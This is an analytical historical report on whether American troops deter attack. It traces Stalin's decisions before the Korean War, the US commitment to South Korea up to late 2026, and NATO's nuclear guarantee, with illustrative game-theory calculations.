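South Korea allows an imperfect comparison between having American troops and not having them, which West Berlin does not, because the garrison there stayed through every crisis. The last American combat troops left South Korea in June 1949, and North Korea invaded a year later. American soldiers came back to fight and stayed after the armistice of 1953, and the North has not invaded since. But much else changed between the two periods, and the records of Stalin's decisions only partly support the idea that he approved the war because the troops had gone.

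Japan ruled Korea until 1945, when Soviet troops occupied the country north of the 38th parallel and American troops occupied the south. By the end of 1948 each half had its own government, under Kim Il Sung in Pyongyang and Syngman Rhee in Seoul, and each leader hoped to rule the whole country. Kim Il Sung needed Soviet weapons and permission to attack, so preventing an invasion meant deterring Stalin. Historians can follow Stalin's reasoning unusually closely because Moscow released about 1,200 pages of high-level documents in the 1990s. Weathersby introduced and translated them in *New Russian Documents on the Korean War*.

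### Two refusals

Kim Il Sung met Stalin in Moscow on 5 March 1949. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Notes of the Conversation between Comrade I.V. Stalin and a Governmental Delegation* (1949), they mostly discussed credits, machinery and a railway. Near the end, Kim mentioned the American troops while asking for naval help. Stalin asked how many there were, and Kim said up to 20,000. Kim put the South Korean army at about 60,000, and Stalin jokingly asked whether he was afraid of it.

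On 7 March, Kim Il Sung proposed an invasion of the South to Stalin, in a conversation that Weathersby (2002), in *Should We Fear This?*, quotes from a manuscript by two Russian scholars. Stalin refused and gave three reasons: the North Korean army did not have overwhelming superiority, American troops were still in the South and would interfere, and an attack would break the Soviet-American agreement on the 38th parallel, which made interference more likely still. Nobody had proposed a war when Stalin asked about American troops two days earlier, but some accounts merge the two meetings and make his question seem like a response to the invasion plan.

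Poast and Reiter (2021), in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, take this as proof that a sizeable force deters by making a quick conquest unlikely. Stalin's first reason supports them, but his third is about whether Washington would choose to fight. His second fits either explanation, since 20,000 soldiers could both slow an invasion and draw their government into it. The real garrison was much smaller than Stalin's visitors thought. By early 1949 the United States had cut it to a single reinforced regiment of about 7,500 men, which is much closer to a tripwire. Deterrence depends on what the adversary believes, so the inflated figure is the one that matters for explaining Stalin's thinking. But it is risky to conclude from this case that only a large force would have worked.

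Stalin at first saw the planned American withdrawal as a threat rather than an opportunity. In April he told Terentii Shtykov, his ambassador in Pyongyang, that Washington was withdrawing to free the South Korean army to attack, and he expected an invasion of the North in June. To avoid being drawn in, he closed a Soviet naval base and two air force liaison offices in North Korea. He was wrong about Washington, which had postponed the withdrawal four times for fear that South Korea would collapse. Weathersby notes that some South Korean officials hoped to provoke a clash that would force the Americans to stay, while the head of the American advisers warned that if the South invaded, his men would leave and the economic aid would stop. The American troops had been restraining South Korea as well as protecting it, and their departure made both Korean governments more nervous.

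No invasion came from the South, and in August Kim Il Sung asked again. Tunkin (1949) reported in *Telegram, Tunkin to Vyshinsky* that in early September Kim also asked for permission to seize the Ongjin peninsula, just below the 38th parallel. Moscow replied with a list of questions. In *Telegram from Gromyko to Tunkin at the Soviet Embassy in Pyongyang*, Gromyko (1949) asked, among other things, whether any American troops remained and what the Americans could do if the North attacked.

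Grigorii Tunkin, the Soviet chargé d'affaires, replied with an official figure of 500 American advisers and an unconfirmed intelligence estimate of 900 advisers and 1,500 soldiers and security officers (Tunkin 1949, *Telegram from Tunkin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*). North Korea now had 97,500 men under arms, with 64 tanks and 75 aircraft. Even so, the embassy advised against an attack. It thought the North was too weak to win quickly, and it expected the Americans to intervene more decisively than they had in China, because they had just failed there.

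On 24 September the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, refused both the general attack and the smaller operation. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Politburo Decision to Confirm the Following Directive to the Soviet Ambassador* (1949) gives these reasons: North Korea lacked the necessary superiority, it had done little to prepare an uprising in the South, and a long war would give the Americans cause to interfere.

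| Date | American presence, as Moscow understood it | Stalin's decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 1949 | 15,000 to 20,000 troops | Refused an invasion |
| September 1949 | 500 advisers, or perhaps 2,400 personnel in all | Refused an invasion and a limited attack |
| January 1950 | No known change | Agreed to help and invited Kim Il Sung to Moscow |
| April 1950 | No known change | Approved an invasion if Mao Zedong agreed |

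The troop withdrawal alone cannot explain why Stalin approved the attack. When he refused for the second time, nearly all the troops had already gone, and their number had hardly changed when he gave his approval months later. The withdrawal may still have been necessary for his approval, since it removed one of his objections from March.

### What Stalin thought had changed

The fullest statement of Stalin's reasons is a summary of his talks with Kim Il Sung in April 1950, prepared by a department of the Soviet Communist Party. Stalin said that Mao could now spare troops for Korea because the communists had won the Chinese civil war in 1949, and that the Americans had not fought to save the Nationalists. The Soviet Union now had an alliance with China and had tested an atomic bomb. Information from the United States also indicated that the mood there was against interfering.

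Weathersby told American RadioWorks that Stalin offered Chinese soldiers before he had discussed the matter with Mao. Stalin insisted that Kim Il Sung get Mao's consent, and warned that the Soviet Union would not fight even if the Americans did. The plan was for a fait accompli, which Stalin wanted finished before the "Southerners and Americans" had time to come to their senses. Kim promised victory in three days, and his foreign minister, Pak Hon-yong, predicted that 200,000 party members would lead an uprising in the South.

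The Peking University historian Donggil Kim (2011), in *Stalin's Korean U-Turn*, doubts that the Soviet atomic bomb or the Chinese revolution changed Stalin's mind. Both came before the end of 1949, yet Stalin rebuked Shtykov on 30 October for encouraging border clashes, and in December he agreed with Mao that China needed several years of peace. This is a good argument against treating either event as the trigger, but both may still have mattered, since Stalin himself listed them as reasons. Several conditions may have been necessary, and the last one met need not have been the most important. The timing also counts against Poast and Reiter, since the troops left before either event.

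Donggil Kim's explanation begins with the treaty talks of January 1950, in which Stalin agreed to give up Soviet privileges in China, including a railway and a naval base. Kim argues that a war in Korea would tie the Americans down in Asia, give the Soviet Union time to strengthen its position in Europe, and make China more dependent on Moscow. He adds that Stalin expected and even wanted American intervention, citing a telegram Stalin sent to the Czechoslovak leader Klement Gottwald in August 1950.

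The telegram is weak evidence for what Stalin wanted in the spring. He sent it two months after the Americans had intervened, when he had good reason to present a miscalculation as a plan. In June and early July he acted as though he wanted to keep them out. On about 20 June he refused to let Soviet personnel sail with the North Korean landing force, in case their presence gave Washington a pretext to intervene. On 1 July, just after President Truman committed American forces, he anxiously asked Shtykov whether the North Koreans were frightened and urged them to finish the war before more help reached the South.

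Doubts about American will could explain Stalin's approval even though he kept worrying about intervention. In the first section's example, with a prize worth 10 and a loss of 90 if the United States responded, an attack was worthwhile only if the chance of a response was below 10%. Suppose that China will supply the soldiers if things go wrong, which reduces the Soviet Union's loss to 20. The threshold then rises to 10/30, or about 33%. Stalin could put the chance of American intervention at 25%, worry about it every day, and still think the war worth starting. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning fits what he did. He demanded speed and secrecy to lower the risk of intervention, and arranged for China to bear losses that would otherwise have fallen on the Soviet Union.

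The documents are therefore consistent with both sides of the argument about tripwires. Stalin cared about the local balance of power, because a weak South Korea made a quick victory possible. He also cared about American will, and by April he believed it was weaker than he had feared in the autumn. The alliance with China mattered to both.

### Acheson's speech

Many Americans and South Koreans blamed the Korean War on a speech that Dean Acheson, then Secretary of State, gave on 12 January 1950. He described an American "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific. In the text published by the CIA, the line runs from the Aleutian Islands off Alaska through Japan and the Ryukyu Islands to the Philippines, leaving out South Korea and Taiwan. Stalin agreed to help Kim Il Sung eighteen days later, so it looked as if the speech had encouraged him.

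*Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined* (Matray 2002) shows that that reading leaves out a great deal. Acheson told countries beyond the perimeter to rely first on their own resistance and then on the United Nations, which he called no weak reed. He was also trying to persuade Congress to pay for aid to South Korea, and said it would be madness to abandon the effort. Matray thinks Acheson also meant to warn Rhee that he had no unconditional guarantee and should not start a war. General Douglas MacArthur had publicly described much the same perimeter in March 1949.

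Moscow and Beijing do not seem to have taken the speech at face value. Donggil Kim describes a meeting on 17 January at which Mao told two senior Soviet ministers that it was a smokescreen for an American occupation of Taiwan. Mao's remark is useful but limited evidence, because neither side had a reason to call the speech frank. Acheson had accused the Soviet Union of trying to detach parts of China, and the ministers wanted Mao to denounce him. Even if both sides believed Washington was lying about Taiwan, that is weak evidence of what they expected in Korea.

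Some testimony suggests that the speech did have an effect. Matray reports that a former Soviet official told three historians that Stalin had studied it carefully and was influenced by it. A former North Korean journalist recalled that Kim Il Sung was excited by the news. Both were remembering events decades later. Matray concludes that the speech had little if any effect, because Stalin feared intervention until the invasion began. That fear does not quite rule out an effect, since, as the arithmetic above suggests, Stalin could have put the chance of intervention at 40% before the speech and 25% after it.

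The policy behind the speech probably mattered more than the speech. Weathersby suspects that the information Stalin mentioned in April was NSC-48, a secret American strategy paper of December 1949 that left the Asian mainland outside the perimeter. She suggests that it reached him through the British spy Donald Maclean in Washington. That is doubtful because Maclean had moved to Cairo in 1948, but another Soviet agent, Kim Philby, was in Washington by late 1949. If Stalin had read the paper, he learned little from the speech. In his own defense, Acheson later made the fair point that the Russians would have learned more from the two years of pressure to bring the troops home and from Congress's defeat of a small aid bill for Korea.

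### The advisers and the American decision

About 500 American advisers were still in South Korea when the North attacked on 25 June 1950. Poast and Reiter count them as a tripwire force that failed. The advisers fit that description in size, since they could not have stopped an army, and some American officials had used the word "tripwire" for what would remain after the withdrawal. In July 1949 Soviet radio stations called the withdrawal a trick, and a digest of the broadcasts preserved by ibiblio (1949) includes the claim that the 500-man mission would control the South Korean army.

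Yet in 1950 Washington had given Moscow almost no reason to expect a war if the advisers were killed. It had no treaty with South Korea, and in its strategy papers it planned to help the country with money and advice. The advisers were there to train an army, and nobody had warned Moscow against attacking them. The closest Washington came to a threat about them was a warning that they would leave if the South started the fighting.

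Korea in 1950 is good evidence that a small American presence does not deter when the government behind it seems uninterested. It is much weaker evidence about a small force backed by a firm public commitment, the case Schelling had in mind. Berlin fits that case better, because Washington had publicly staked its reputation there.

The United States then intervened, which Stalin had hoped it would not do. Truman sent air and naval forces within days and committed ground troops on 30 June. More than 36,000 Americans died in the war. Donggil Kim reports that Truman believed communists everywhere would grow bolder if South Korea fell, and that his advisers considered Korea the only threatened area where American forces could quickly take the offensive. Kim does not list the fate of the American advisers in South Korea among these reasons. The United States went to war over South Korea even though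 the country was outside its defensive perimeter and had no American tripwire force.

Stalin helped bring the United States into the war, even without an American garrison in South Korea to act as a tripwire, by choosing an attack too blatant to ignore. The original plan was to start with a local battle on the Ongjin peninsula, so that nobody could be sure who had started it, and widen the war once the South struck back. On 21 June Kim Il Sung warned that the South had learned of the attack and proposed advancing along the whole front at once. Stalin agreed the same day. Weathersby thinks this was a disastrous mistake, because an open invasion reminded Western leaders of Hitler's.

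A clear commitment in 1949 might have prevented the war, since American resolve turned out to be much stronger than Stalin believed, and a binding promise is most valuable when an adversary underestimates resolve. But Truman and Acheson decided to defend South Korea only after the invasion, when the alternative looked worse than it had on paper, so in 1949 they had no such intention to announce. Leaving the regiment in South Korea could have created that intention, but American military leaders wanted the troops elsewhere, for reasons that seemed good at the time.

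### When a large army did not deter

Bigger forces do not always deter an attack, as the autumn of 1950 showed. After a landing at Inchon in September, American and allied troops broke the North Korean army and advanced towards China. China attacked them even though they were numerous and well armed, and the United States had clearly shown that it would fight in Korea.

Stalin had urged Mao to send troops. In October he argued that America was not ready for a big war, and that if one was inevitable, it should come before Japan rearmed. "Should we fear this?" he asked, and said they should not. Weathersby reads this as bravado, and Stalin's next steps support her reading. When China at first declined to send troops, he ordered Kim Il Sung to evacuate North Korea. When China changed its mind, he sent aircraft and tanks, with crews in Chinese uniforms, to train Chinese forces, and forbade Soviet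 pilots to chase American planes over enemy-held territory.

The same American power had opposite effects on its two main adversaries. Stalin was prepared to lose North Korea rather than fight the United States directly, but Mao had more reason to think that waiting would leave a hostile army on his border. The American force was strong enough to frighten Beijing and came with no assurance that Beijing trusted. Peace on the existing terms had become worth less to China, so a much higher risk of war was needed to deter it.

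### The treaty and the garrison after 1953

The fighting ended in July 1953 with an armistice, and no peace treaty has followed. Rhee had opposed an armistice and tried to wreck the talks by releasing thousands of prisoners. He went along with it in return for a mutual defence treaty with the United States, which the two countries signed in October 1953 and which took effect a year later.

The 1953 Mutual Defense Treaty binds the United States only loosely. Article III declares that each party would regard an armed attack on the other in the Pacific area as dangerous to its own safety and "would act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". The treaty does not specify the action, so an American president could respond with something short of war. Another article gives the United States the right to station forces in South Korea but imposes no duty to do so.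 Either party can leave on one year's notice. The Senate added an understanding that the promise covers only an external attack on territory that Washington recognises as lawfully South Korean, so Rhee could not invade the North and then invoke the treaty. These terms are consistent with Reiter's view that governments bind themselves no more than they must.

The troops made the American commitment look firmer than the treaty's text did. After the armistice the United States kept two divisions in the country, with many of their soldiers on the main western route from the border to Seoul, which lies about 30 miles from the front line. Until 1971 American soldiers manned part of that line. They would have been among the first to die in an invasion, but two divisions with tanks and artillery could also fight, so they were not a tripwire force as this report defines the term.

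An American general also commanded the South Korean army. Swissinfo's *EE.UU. deja la puerta abierta a reducir sus tropas* reports that Seoul handed over operational control during the war and that a combined command took it over in 1978. South Korea has since regained control in peacetime, but an American would still command its forces in a war. This makes it hard for Washington to stay out of a war and gives it a say in whether South Korea escalates.

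The United States began deploying nuclear weapons in South Korea in January 1958. The Eisenhower administration wanted to use them to save money on troops. To bring them in, it had to set aside an armistice clause that barred both sides from introducing new kinds of weapons. By the late 1960s the United States had roughly 950 nuclear warheads in the South, for artillery, rockets, aircraft and land mines. It removed the last of them in 1991, as part of a wider withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War.

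Meanwhile South Korea had become much stronger. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung guessed that its army had 60,000 men. By 1960 it had about 600,000 men under arms. On Stalin's figures, Americans made up a quarter of all the troops defending the South in 1949. Today they make up about 6%, with about 28,000 Americans and some 450,000 South Koreans. This headcount understates the American contribution, which would also include aircraft, intelligence and ammunition. But even without American troops, the South would now have a far larger army than the one that collapsed in 1950.

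### Killings at Panmunjom and other violence short of war

North Korean attacks continued while American troops remained in South Korea. In the late 1960s North Korean infiltrators and border patrols killed several hundred South Korean soldiers and about forty Americans. In January 1968 a commando team came within a few hundred yards of the presidential residence in Seoul. Two days later North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo*, killing one sailor and holding the other 82 men for eleven months. In April 1969 it shot down an American reconnaissance plane with 31 men on board. President Nixon considered retaliating but instead resumed the flights with escorts.

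The best-known incident took place on 18 August 1976 in the Joint Security Area at Panmunjom, the part of the border zone where the two sides meet. A work party had gone to prune a poplar that blocked the view between two guard posts. A North Korean officer ordered the men to stop. When they carried on, his soldiers attacked them with clubs and the workers' axes, killing two American officers, Captain Arthur Bonifas and First Lieutenant Mark Barrett.

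Washington raised the alert level of its forces in Korea and sent fighters, bombers and an aircraft carrier. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger favoured a military strike, but President Ford chose a less dangerous response. Three days after the killings, American engineers returned and cut the tree down with chainsaws. Armed American and South Korean soldiers guarded them, with helicopters and B-52 bombers in the air. North Korean troops watched but did not interfere. Kim Il Sung soon sent a message calling the incident regrettable, and the two sides later divided the area to keep their guards apart.

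In these cases, the presence of American troops let a president choose how to respond. In 1976 the president chose to show overwhelming force while doing almost no damage, which gave the North an easy way to stop. The cases also show that an American death does not always lead to war, though no serious advocate of tripwires claims that it does. The axe attack was over a tree and did not threaten South Korea with conquest.

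After 1976, North Korea's deadliest attacks targeted South Koreans. A bomb in Rangoon killed 17 South Koreans in 1983, including four cabinet ministers, and another bomb destroyed an airliner with 115 people on board in 1987. In 2010 a torpedo sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors, though Pyongyang denied sinking it. Later that year North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians. North Korea may have chosen these targets because it was wary of killing Americans, but it could equally have attacked where it had the opportunity. Either way, the alliance did not protect South Koreans from violence on this scale. American officials worked to limit Seoul's response to the shelling because a larger one might have drawn the United States into a war.

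### Carter's plan and the move south

Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 having promised to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. He planned to bring them home over four or five years and leave the air force, support units and the treaty in place. If he had succeeded, historians could have compared South Korea with and without American infantry in the path of attack, with the rest of the commitment unchanged.

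Congress and Japan objected to Carter's withdrawal plan. Major General John Singlaub, a senior officer in Seoul, told a newspaper that it would lead to war, and Carter removed him from his post. New intelligence then indicated that the North Korean army was much larger than Washington had believed. Carter suspended the plan in July 1979, after about 3,000 troops had left.

Carter could lawfully have withdrawn the troops despite the treaty, but political opposition from the army, Congress and an ally stopped him. A garrison gains supporters like these over the years, and they strengthen the commitment by making the troops hard to withdraw, long before any soldier is killed. North Korea's failure to attack in those years proves little, because the announcement that American infantry would leave by 1982 gave it a good reason to wait.

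The next large change, which the two governments agreed on in 2003 and 2004, went ahead. It moved most American troops from the border area and central Seoul to bases farther south, mainly Camp Humphreys at Pyeongtaek, about 40 miles from the capital. United States Forces Korea opened its headquarters there in 2018. An artillery brigade stayed north of Seoul, but most of the soldiers no longer stood between the North Korean army and the capital, its main objective. Meanwhile, the number of American troops in South Korea had fallen from about 37,000 to 28,500.

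If the troops were purely a tripwire, moving them to Pyeongtaek would have been a serious loss, since North Korea could in theory take Seoul while avoiding most American bases. But they may be more useful as a fighting force where fewer of them would die in the first hours. The American government chose the arrangement that preserved its forces and gave it more time to decide. Americans are still at risk, because missiles can reach Pyeongtaek and well over 100,000 American civilians live in South Korea.

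### The commitment in late 2026

The figure of 28,500 has since become politically significant in itself. According to UA.News' *Number of US military personnel assigned to South Korea falls to 22,332*, citing the Korea Herald, 22,332 American personnel had permanent assignments in the country on 30 September 2026, the lowest number since the Pentagon's current records began in 2008. About 6,000 more were there on rotation, which brings the total to roughly 28,300. The recent decline is mostly in the air force, which has lost 1,345 people since December 2024, while the army has gained 335. The opposite change would probably be better for deterrence by fighting power, though personnel counts are a poor guide to the aircraft available.

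A former South Korean deputy defence minister told the Korea Herald that rotational units are easier to send elsewhere in a crisis. Units that Washington can move to another theatre do less to tie its hands in Korea, and so are a weaker guarantee.

The two governments have been arguing over wording for the same reason. From 2008 to 2019, the statement after their annual defence meeting promised to keep American forces at the current level. The 2020 statement left that promise out. South Korea's defence minister said at the time that the Americans had long found it a burden because troop rotations sometimes raised the number above 30,000 (KBS World, *Verteidigungschef*). The Biden administration restored the promise. VOA's *US, South Korea Plan for Broader, More Ambitious Alliance* (2021) described a promise that covered troop levels and the full range of American capabilities, including nuclear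 weapons.

The reference to a troop level disappeared again in November 2025. *Seoul, Washington alter wording on U.S. forces in Korea* (Yun, 2025) reports that Seoul pressed for the old language until the last stage of the talks and that Washington objected. They compromised on a promise to maintain the forces to uphold South Korea's defence posture, without specifying a level. Congress has tried to limit the executive branch's freedom to reduce the forces, though fairly loosely. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 restricts spending on any cut below 28,500 troops, but only under certain conditions, and it leaves the mix of permanent and rotational troops to the Pentagon.

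South Korea's government also wants wartime command of its own army before President Lee Jae-myung's term ends in 2030, and plans to raise defence spending to 3.5% of national income. Opponents of the transfer fear that it would weaken the American commitment, since an American general would no longer be in charge at the start of a war. The allies had hoped to make progress on the transfer at their 2026 defence meeting, but The Korea Times' *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* (2026) reported that the meeting had been postponed, which the American government attributed to scheduling conflicts. The second of three stages of checks for the transfer was still under way.

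The official mission is still to enforce the armistice, deter aggression and defend South Korea, according to Song's (2026) *Humphreys Meeting Highlights Unwavering ROK-U.S. Commitment to Peace*, an account from the American command. But the allies now prepare for a wider war. In December 2026 General Xavier Brunson, the American commander, said that exercises now include a team working on how to keep China and Russia out of a Korean war. The Korea Times' *Allies train for possible Chinese, Russian intervention in Korean Peninsula conflict* (2026) also reports that he wants a new army unit in South Korea to help detect threats across the region, though nobody had decided to send it. These plans for fighting and regional surveillance have little to do with a tripwire force, whose soldiers are there mainly to stand in an attacker's path.

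### Why the long peace is hard to explain

Since 1953, South Korea has had a treaty with the United States, American combat troops on its soil, a strong army of its own and American nuclear protection, none of which it had in June 1950. This is strong evidence that the four together deter invasion, or at least that invasion stopped being attractive once they were in place. Because all four differ between the two periods, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

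The United States has changed parts of its commitment at different times, which makes it a little easier to judge their separate effects. It withdrew one of its two divisions in 1971, removed its nuclear weapons from the South in 1991 and moved its troops away from the border after 2004. No invasion followed any of these steps, but the division, the warheads and the positions near the border may still have helped to prevent one. Suppose that each of the four protections would be enough on its own to prevent an invasion in 70% of the situations in which the North was tempted, and that they fail independently. With all four, the North would invade in 0.8% of those situations (0.3 to the fourth power). With three, it would invade in 2.7%. Removing one protection would therefore more than triple the risk, yet half a century would probably still pass without an invasion.

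After 1991 the United States no longer stored nuclear warheads in Korea, but its submarines and bombers could still deliver nuclear weapons there. North Korea lost its Soviet patron and much of its economy in the early 1990s, then built nuclear weapons, which it first tested in 2006. Since it may now be able to hit American cities, the old worry about a choice between suicide and surrender now applies to Korea too.

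North Korea's desire to invade is less certain after 1953 than it was in 1950. Before the 1950 invasion, Kim Il Sung repeatedly asked Moscow for permission to attack; Donggil Kim counts forty-eight requests. In April 1975, with South Vietnam about to fall, Kim Il Sung declared in Beijing that in a war Korea would lose only its dividing line and would gain reunification. This suggests that he was still tempted to invade two decades after the armistice, so general deterrence is a more plausible explanation for the peace of those years than lack of interest. By most accounts China gave him no encouragement, which suggests that the caution of North Korea's allies helped keep the peace along with the strength of its enemies, as Stalin's caution had in 1949.

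Of the four protections, the South Korean army probably did the most to change the military problem. Stalin would support a war only if the North could win before the Americans could intervene, and Kim Il Sung had promised him victory in three days. An army of several hundred thousand dug in north of Seoul makes such a victory very hard to promise. Poast and Reiter cite a 2021 RAND report, according to which the American forces are "modest" and the North would be most tempted to attack if it came to believe it could win in seven days. The American commitment matters because a war lasting more than a week would bring in the United States, and Pyongyang has known since 1950 that this can happen even when Washington seems set to stay out.

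## NATO's nuclear guarantee to Western Europe

West Berlin was a small part of a larger American promise to defend Western Europe. In April 1949 the United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty with Canada and ten European countries, and within a few years it was threatening to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet armies attacked them. The Korean War had shown that Americans would fight for a country they had never promised to defend, but it was harder to believe that they would accept the destruction of New York or Chicago to protect an ally.

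At first, NATO's guarantee had little to do with nuclear weapons. In *The Primacy of Alliance*, Freedman (2013) recalls its supporters' argument in 1949 that neither the Kaiser in 1914 nor Hitler in 1939 would have gone to war had he known he would end up fighting the United States. They argued that a peacetime alliance would make the American commitment clear in advance.

### Massive retaliation

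President Truman's government wanted the allies to match the East's conventional forces. In 1952 they agreed on a target of about 96 divisions, which they never came close to meeting. Most European governments were short of money after the war, and some were fighting in their colonies. Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, thought the rearmament programme financially foolish. He chose instead to threaten massive nuclear retaliation, a policy that his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced in January 1954. Dulles said the United States would retaliate "by means and at places of our choosing", so Washington could still decide how to respond to an attack.

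West Germany agreed to rearm as it joined NATO, and in return the allies agreed to defend its eastern border. They made this bargain while they still hoped for a balance of conventional forces. After Eisenhower scaled back those forces, the allies could keep their promise only by threatening to use nuclear weapons first. Freedman notes that the Americans meant to rely on this threat only until the Soviet Union caught up. NATO kept the threat even as the Soviet arsenal grew, because the allies had not built the armies to replace it.

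In 1958 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker that he will fail to take his target, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces him that he will suffer for taking it. Many Western strategists would have preferred denial. European governments mostly preferred punishment because it was cheaper and because two conventional wars had already ruined their countries. A strategy that made a third look survivable might have tempted Moscow to start one. That argument is reasonable, but the allies were still partly responsible for the credibility problem, because they could have paid for more denial and decided that a doubtful nuclear threat was better value.

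### Warheads and troops in the path of an attack

To make the threat more believable, the United States put weapons and people where a Soviet attack would run into them. Freedman gives Cold War figures of about 7,000 short-range nuclear weapons and 300,000 American troops in Europe. The weapons included bombs, artillery shells and land mines.

An army of that size could slow a Soviet advance, so it was not a tripwire force in the strict sense. But Kennedy described it in similar terms when he visited French President Charles de Gaulle in 1961. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), he said one reason for stationing troops in Europe was to make the Soviets understand that attacking the allies would be "physically and automatically an attack on the United States".

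The United States also gave its allies a part in using the weapons. Several European air forces trained to drop American bombs from their own aircraft, while the United States kept custody of the bombs and a veto over their use. Slantchev recalls serious proposals to go further and give the West Germans direct control of NATO nuclear weapons, on the theory that a country with invaders on its own soil could commit itself to using them much more convincingly than the Americans could. The idea had little appeal in Washington because it would have tied American hands by giving the decision to someone else. It also alarmed the countries that Germany had recently occupied.

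In 1959 de Gaulle asked for a French role in decisions on nuclear use. Acting Secretary of State Dillon advised Eisenhower that the United States was "unwilling or unable" to fully meet three demands that de Gaulle had been making since the previous September (*Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower*). Two years later Kennedy told de Gaulle that he was considering transferring some weapons to NATO but could not say who would then give the order to fire them. De Gaulle replied that no one believed any country would place its atomic weapons in the hands of others. The Americans spent several years promoting a fleet of missile ships with crews from different allied countries, then let the idea drop. The allies instead set up the Nuclear Planning Group, where their ministers could discuss plans for weapons that most of them did not control.

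Under these arrangements, an ally could refuse to fly a mission but could not start one without Washington's approval. They did little to bind an American president. They affected Moscow mainly through the location of the warheads, many of which were stored close to where the fighting would be.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling explained how weapons near the front could deter even if no president would choose to use them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he described a "threat that leaves something to chance", the idea behind brinkmanship. A government that cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still take part in a conflict that might become nuclear. Soldiers might fire a nuclear shell to avoid being overrun, a commander might lose contact with his capital, or one side might mistake a conventional raid for the start of a nuclear strike. Khrushchev used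 the same fear of losing control when he claimed that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin.

An invented example shows why this might work, and what it requires. Suppose that losing Western Europe would cost the United States 100 and a nuclear war would cost it 1,000. It would never deliberately choose the war. But suppose it can fight a conventional defence that succeeds with probability s, and that the fighting carries a risk r of becoming nuclear whatever the leaders want. Fighting is then worth

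−1,000 × r − 100 × (1 − r) × (1 − s),

and the United States will fight if this is better than −100. Now let the Soviet Union gain 50 by taking Western Europe, lose 950 in a nuclear war, and get 0 if its attack fails without one. Attacking a defender who fights is worth

50 × (1 − r) × (1 − s) − 950 × r,

so Moscow holds back if this is below zero.

| Chance that the conventional defence succeeds (s) | Highest nuclear risk Washington would accept | Lowest nuclear risk that would deter Moscow |
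|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

In the bottom row, Schelling's threat works because a 4% risk is high enough to deter the Soviet Union and low enough for the United States to accept. In the other two rows, no level of risk meets both conditions, because any risk high enough to deter the Soviet Union would persuade the United States to stay out. So a threat that leaves something to chance does not replace a conventional defence, and it works best when the fighting has a fair prospect of achieving something.

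The American troops in Western Europe partly solved the problem of making the guarantee credible. If a Soviet army had to fight its way through 300,000 Americans, the shooting would begin before a president could decide whether the war was worth fighting. He could still order a retreat or ask for a ceasefire, but he would have to do so while his soldiers were dying and after the United States had already taken some of the risk.

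Risk also builds up over time. If a battle has a 1% chance of turning nuclear each day, the chance is about 5% after five days and 26% after thirty. A leader who would refuse a 26% gamble might still accept one more day at 1%, and then another. Schelling therefore saw a crisis as a competition in taking risks, which the side more willing to stay in would win.

Freedman (2025), in *Europe's Nuclear Deterrent*, thinks that NATO deterrence relied, roughly, on the possibility of a nuclear response that the allies could not promise, since no improvement in weapons could make a first strike sensible once the Soviet Union could strike back. Reiter's finding that crises almost never escalate by accident weakens this argument less than it weakens the claims about Berlin, because the risk that mattered in Western Europe was of escalation during a large battle between two nuclear-armed armies. No such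 battle has ever been fought, so there is no historical record for estimating that risk.

The idea was also less comfortable for an American president than for a theorist. Kennedy told de Gaulle that because some American companies and battalions had nuclear weapons, a local clash over Berlin might lead to their use. He wanted tighter control and more conventional forces, so that commanders would not have to use nuclear weapons early. By Schelling's logic, this removed some of the chance that made the threat frightening. Kennedy could have replied, as the table suggests, that with stronger conventional forces a smaller nuclear risk is enough to deter. De Gaulle instead concluded that if Washington was raising the threshold for using nuclear weapons, it must have decided that in some cases it would not use them at all.

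### New York for Paris

The American record of de Gaulle's conversation with Kennedy about NATO contains the argument behind the question he is famous for asking, whether Kennedy would trade New York for Paris, but not that phrase. De Gaulle said that when the alliance began, the United States had a practical monopoly of nuclear weapons. Now each superpower could destroy the other, and Washington would find it extremely difficult to decide to use them. He expected it to do so only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. When Kennedy insisted that American and European territory were the same for defence purposes, de Gaulle answered, "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," and then asked how anyone could be certain. He added that in Kennedy's place he would not know either.

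De Gaulle also objected to some strategists' hope of confining a nuclear war to short-range weapons. In such a war, American and Soviet warheads would devastate Western and Central Europe while both superpowers stayed unscathed. He doubted that anyone could stop a war at that stage, but pointed out that Europeans had no reason to welcome such a limit even if it were possible.

Kennedy's best reply was that if France could not trust the United States to risk its own cities, West Germany could not trust France, and the smaller countries that could never afford a bomb would have nobody to trust and might drift towards neutrality. De Gaulle answered that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic. This was a reasonable point, since a Soviet army in West Germany would threaten France far more directly than it would the United States. But France never promised West Germany nuclear protection.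 It tested its first bomb in 1960 and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, and its short-range Pluton missile could reach little beyond German soil. As Freedman observes, West Germans saw the missile as a sign that France might abandon them and then start a nuclear war on their territory.

Senior American officials shared de Gaulle's doubts. At his 1959 confirmation hearings for secretary of state, Christian Herter said he could not conceive of a president starting an all-out nuclear war unless the United States itself was clearly in danger of devastation. Ten years later President Nixon told his National Security Council that the nuclear umbrella in NATO was "a lot of crap". Nixon's remark stayed secret for decades, but Soviet leaders could read Herter's at the time, and they still did not attack. Either they did not want to, or they could be deterred without being very sure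 that the United States would respond.

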